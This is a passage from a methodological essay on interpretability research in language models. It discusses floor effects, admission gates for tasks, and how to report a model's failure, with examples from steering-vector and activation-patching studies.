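A score is near the floor only if it is close to chance. Kean and Boix-Adsera also left out two-digit multiplication, on which Qwen scored 0.500, and called it as uninterpretable as the Raven task. But the model has to write out the product, so guessing would almost never succeed, and a score of 0.500 leaves plenty of room to fall. They instead used one-digit multiplication, on which both models scored perfectly. This is arguably a weaker control, since moderate damage may not show up on such an easy task.

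A floor effect on a hard task can also look like a discovery. Nadaf used activation patching to test whether particular layers carry what a steering vector adds. On the opposite-sentiment task, patching recovered nothing in any of the five models tested. No model scored above 0.05 on that task even with five demonstrations, so there was hardly any correct behaviour to recover. Nadaf instead took the result as a sign that hard tasks have no localised computation to recover.

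Patching also recovered nothing for capital cities in the instruction-tuned Gemma, even though steering had reached 0.982 there. This result can't be a floor effect, and it suggests that zero recovery isn't a reliable sign of a hard task.

When scores are near the floor, even a strong correlation can be meaningless. In base Llama, the more closely two templates' category vectors pointed in the same direction, the worse a vector transferred between the templates, with a correlation of −0.51 and a tiny p-value. Nadaf calls this a floor effect, because the average steering score was only 0.085, and attributes the variation mostly to noise. A single template could also explain much of the correlation. The template "hypernym(X) =" scored 0.40, while the other seven scored between 0.00 and 0.14, and its vector may also have pointed in an unusual direction. The p-value doesn't rule out either explanation,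 because it treats many comparisons among the same eight templates as independent.

### Admission gates

Researchers can avoid floor effects by setting an admission gate, a minimum score that a task must reach before it enters the mechanistic analysis. Todd and colleagues admitted abstractive tasks to their ranking of heads only if the model beat the majority baseline with ten demonstrations, which left 18 tasks for GPT-J. Nadaf required a steering accuracy above 0.10 for the patching analysis.

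A gate excludes tasks the model can't do, since they offer no successful performance to explain. If a model can't translate into Spanish, no head can make an important contribution to its Spanish translations, and including the task would pull every head's average towards zero. The gate also narrows the claim, because a result that holds for the 18 tasks GPT-J can do doesn't show what happens inside it when it attempts a task it can't do.

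Filtering individual items, as Todd and colleagues did when they tested function vectors, narrows the claim further. Suppose a model gets 30% of a task's items right with demonstrations, and a vector restores 60% of those. If the researcher leaves out the items the model got wrong, the published score is 60%, but these successes make up only 18% of the whole dataset.

A gate also makes models harder to compare, because each model may end up with a different set of tasks. Comparing one model's average over 18 tasks with another's average over 30 mixes differences between the models with differences between the tasks. Reporting the average over the tasks that both models passed, alongside the full results, solves this.

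Davidson and colleagues set a stricter requirement in one respect. For each task, the model had to succeed on 20 prompts with each of the five best instructions. This gave them enough correct runs to average, but their instruction vectors therefore represent tasks under wordings that the model handles well. Their results may not carry over to instructions that the model follows only some of the time.

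Nadaf's gate has a different problem, because it selects tasks by the outcome under study. Two failures show why this matters:

| Model and task | Five demonstrations | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, word reversed | 0.28 | 0.085 |
| Mistral 7B, word in uppercase | 0.08 | 0.030 |

Both tasks fall below the 0.10 threshold. Mistral could hardly do its task, at least by this scoring, so excluding that task is reasonable. Gemma could reverse some words when it had demonstrations, but the vector didn't bring out that ability. A study of how well vectors work should count this as a failure of the vector. A gate based on accuracy with demonstrations would have excluded Mistral's task and kept Gemma's.

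Using the same threshold for every task also does not account for differences in chance level. Nadaf's colour task has about eight possible answers, so a vector that only made the model name a random colour would score about 0.125 and pass the threshold, even if the model encoded no information about the colour of any object.

Whether a task passes a gate also depends on how the gate combines templates. Nadaf defines a pass as a mean accuracy above 0.10 over the eight templates, and ten of the 72 combinations of task and model fall short. Yet Nadaf's count of successful steering includes 68 of the 72, the number that pass if each task is judged by its best template. The category task in base Llama has a mean of 0.085 and only one good template, so it fails by its mean but passes by its best template.

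Nadaf says the gate was a response to the failed predictions, so it presumably came after at least some of the results. Using a single threshold was still better than relabelling individual tasks as easy or hard afterwards. But a gate is most convincing when the researcher fixes it in advance, bases it on accuracy with demonstrations, and publishes the excluded tasks' scores so that readers can check whether a different threshold would change the conclusion.

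### Reporting one failure

A useful report of a failure could include details like those from the alphabetical tasks. With ten demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B chose the alphabetically first of five words 21.1% of the time.

| What to report | Entry for this failure |
|---|---|
| Score and chance level | 21.1%, with chance at 20% |
| Uncertainty | 16% to 27%, if the test set has 210 lists |
| What simpler strategies would score | About 95% using first letters, and 47% using only the half of the alphabet |
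| Template and output | The model returns the first listed word of three almost every time |
| Component knowledge | It names first letters almost perfectly |
| Effect of help | 89.7% with trained head weights |
| Checks still to run | An instruction, a breakdown of the wrong answers by list position, and spelled-out words |

Together, these results suggest that the model didn't infer the rule. The most useful remaining check is to add an instruction such as "Choose the word that comes first in alphabetical order", preferably keeping the demonstrations and using an instruction-tuned model. If the score rises sharply, the demonstrations were probably the problem. If it doesn't, the researcher would need to re-examine the model's comparison of letters.

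Until then, the written conclusion could be:

Llama 3.1 8B did no better than guessing at choosing the alphabetically first of five words when given ten demonstrations. It probably didn't infer the rule, since it performed well once its head weights were trained. The low score doesn't show that the model lacks the necessary spelling knowledge, and it doesn't rule out spelling shortcuts on other tasks.
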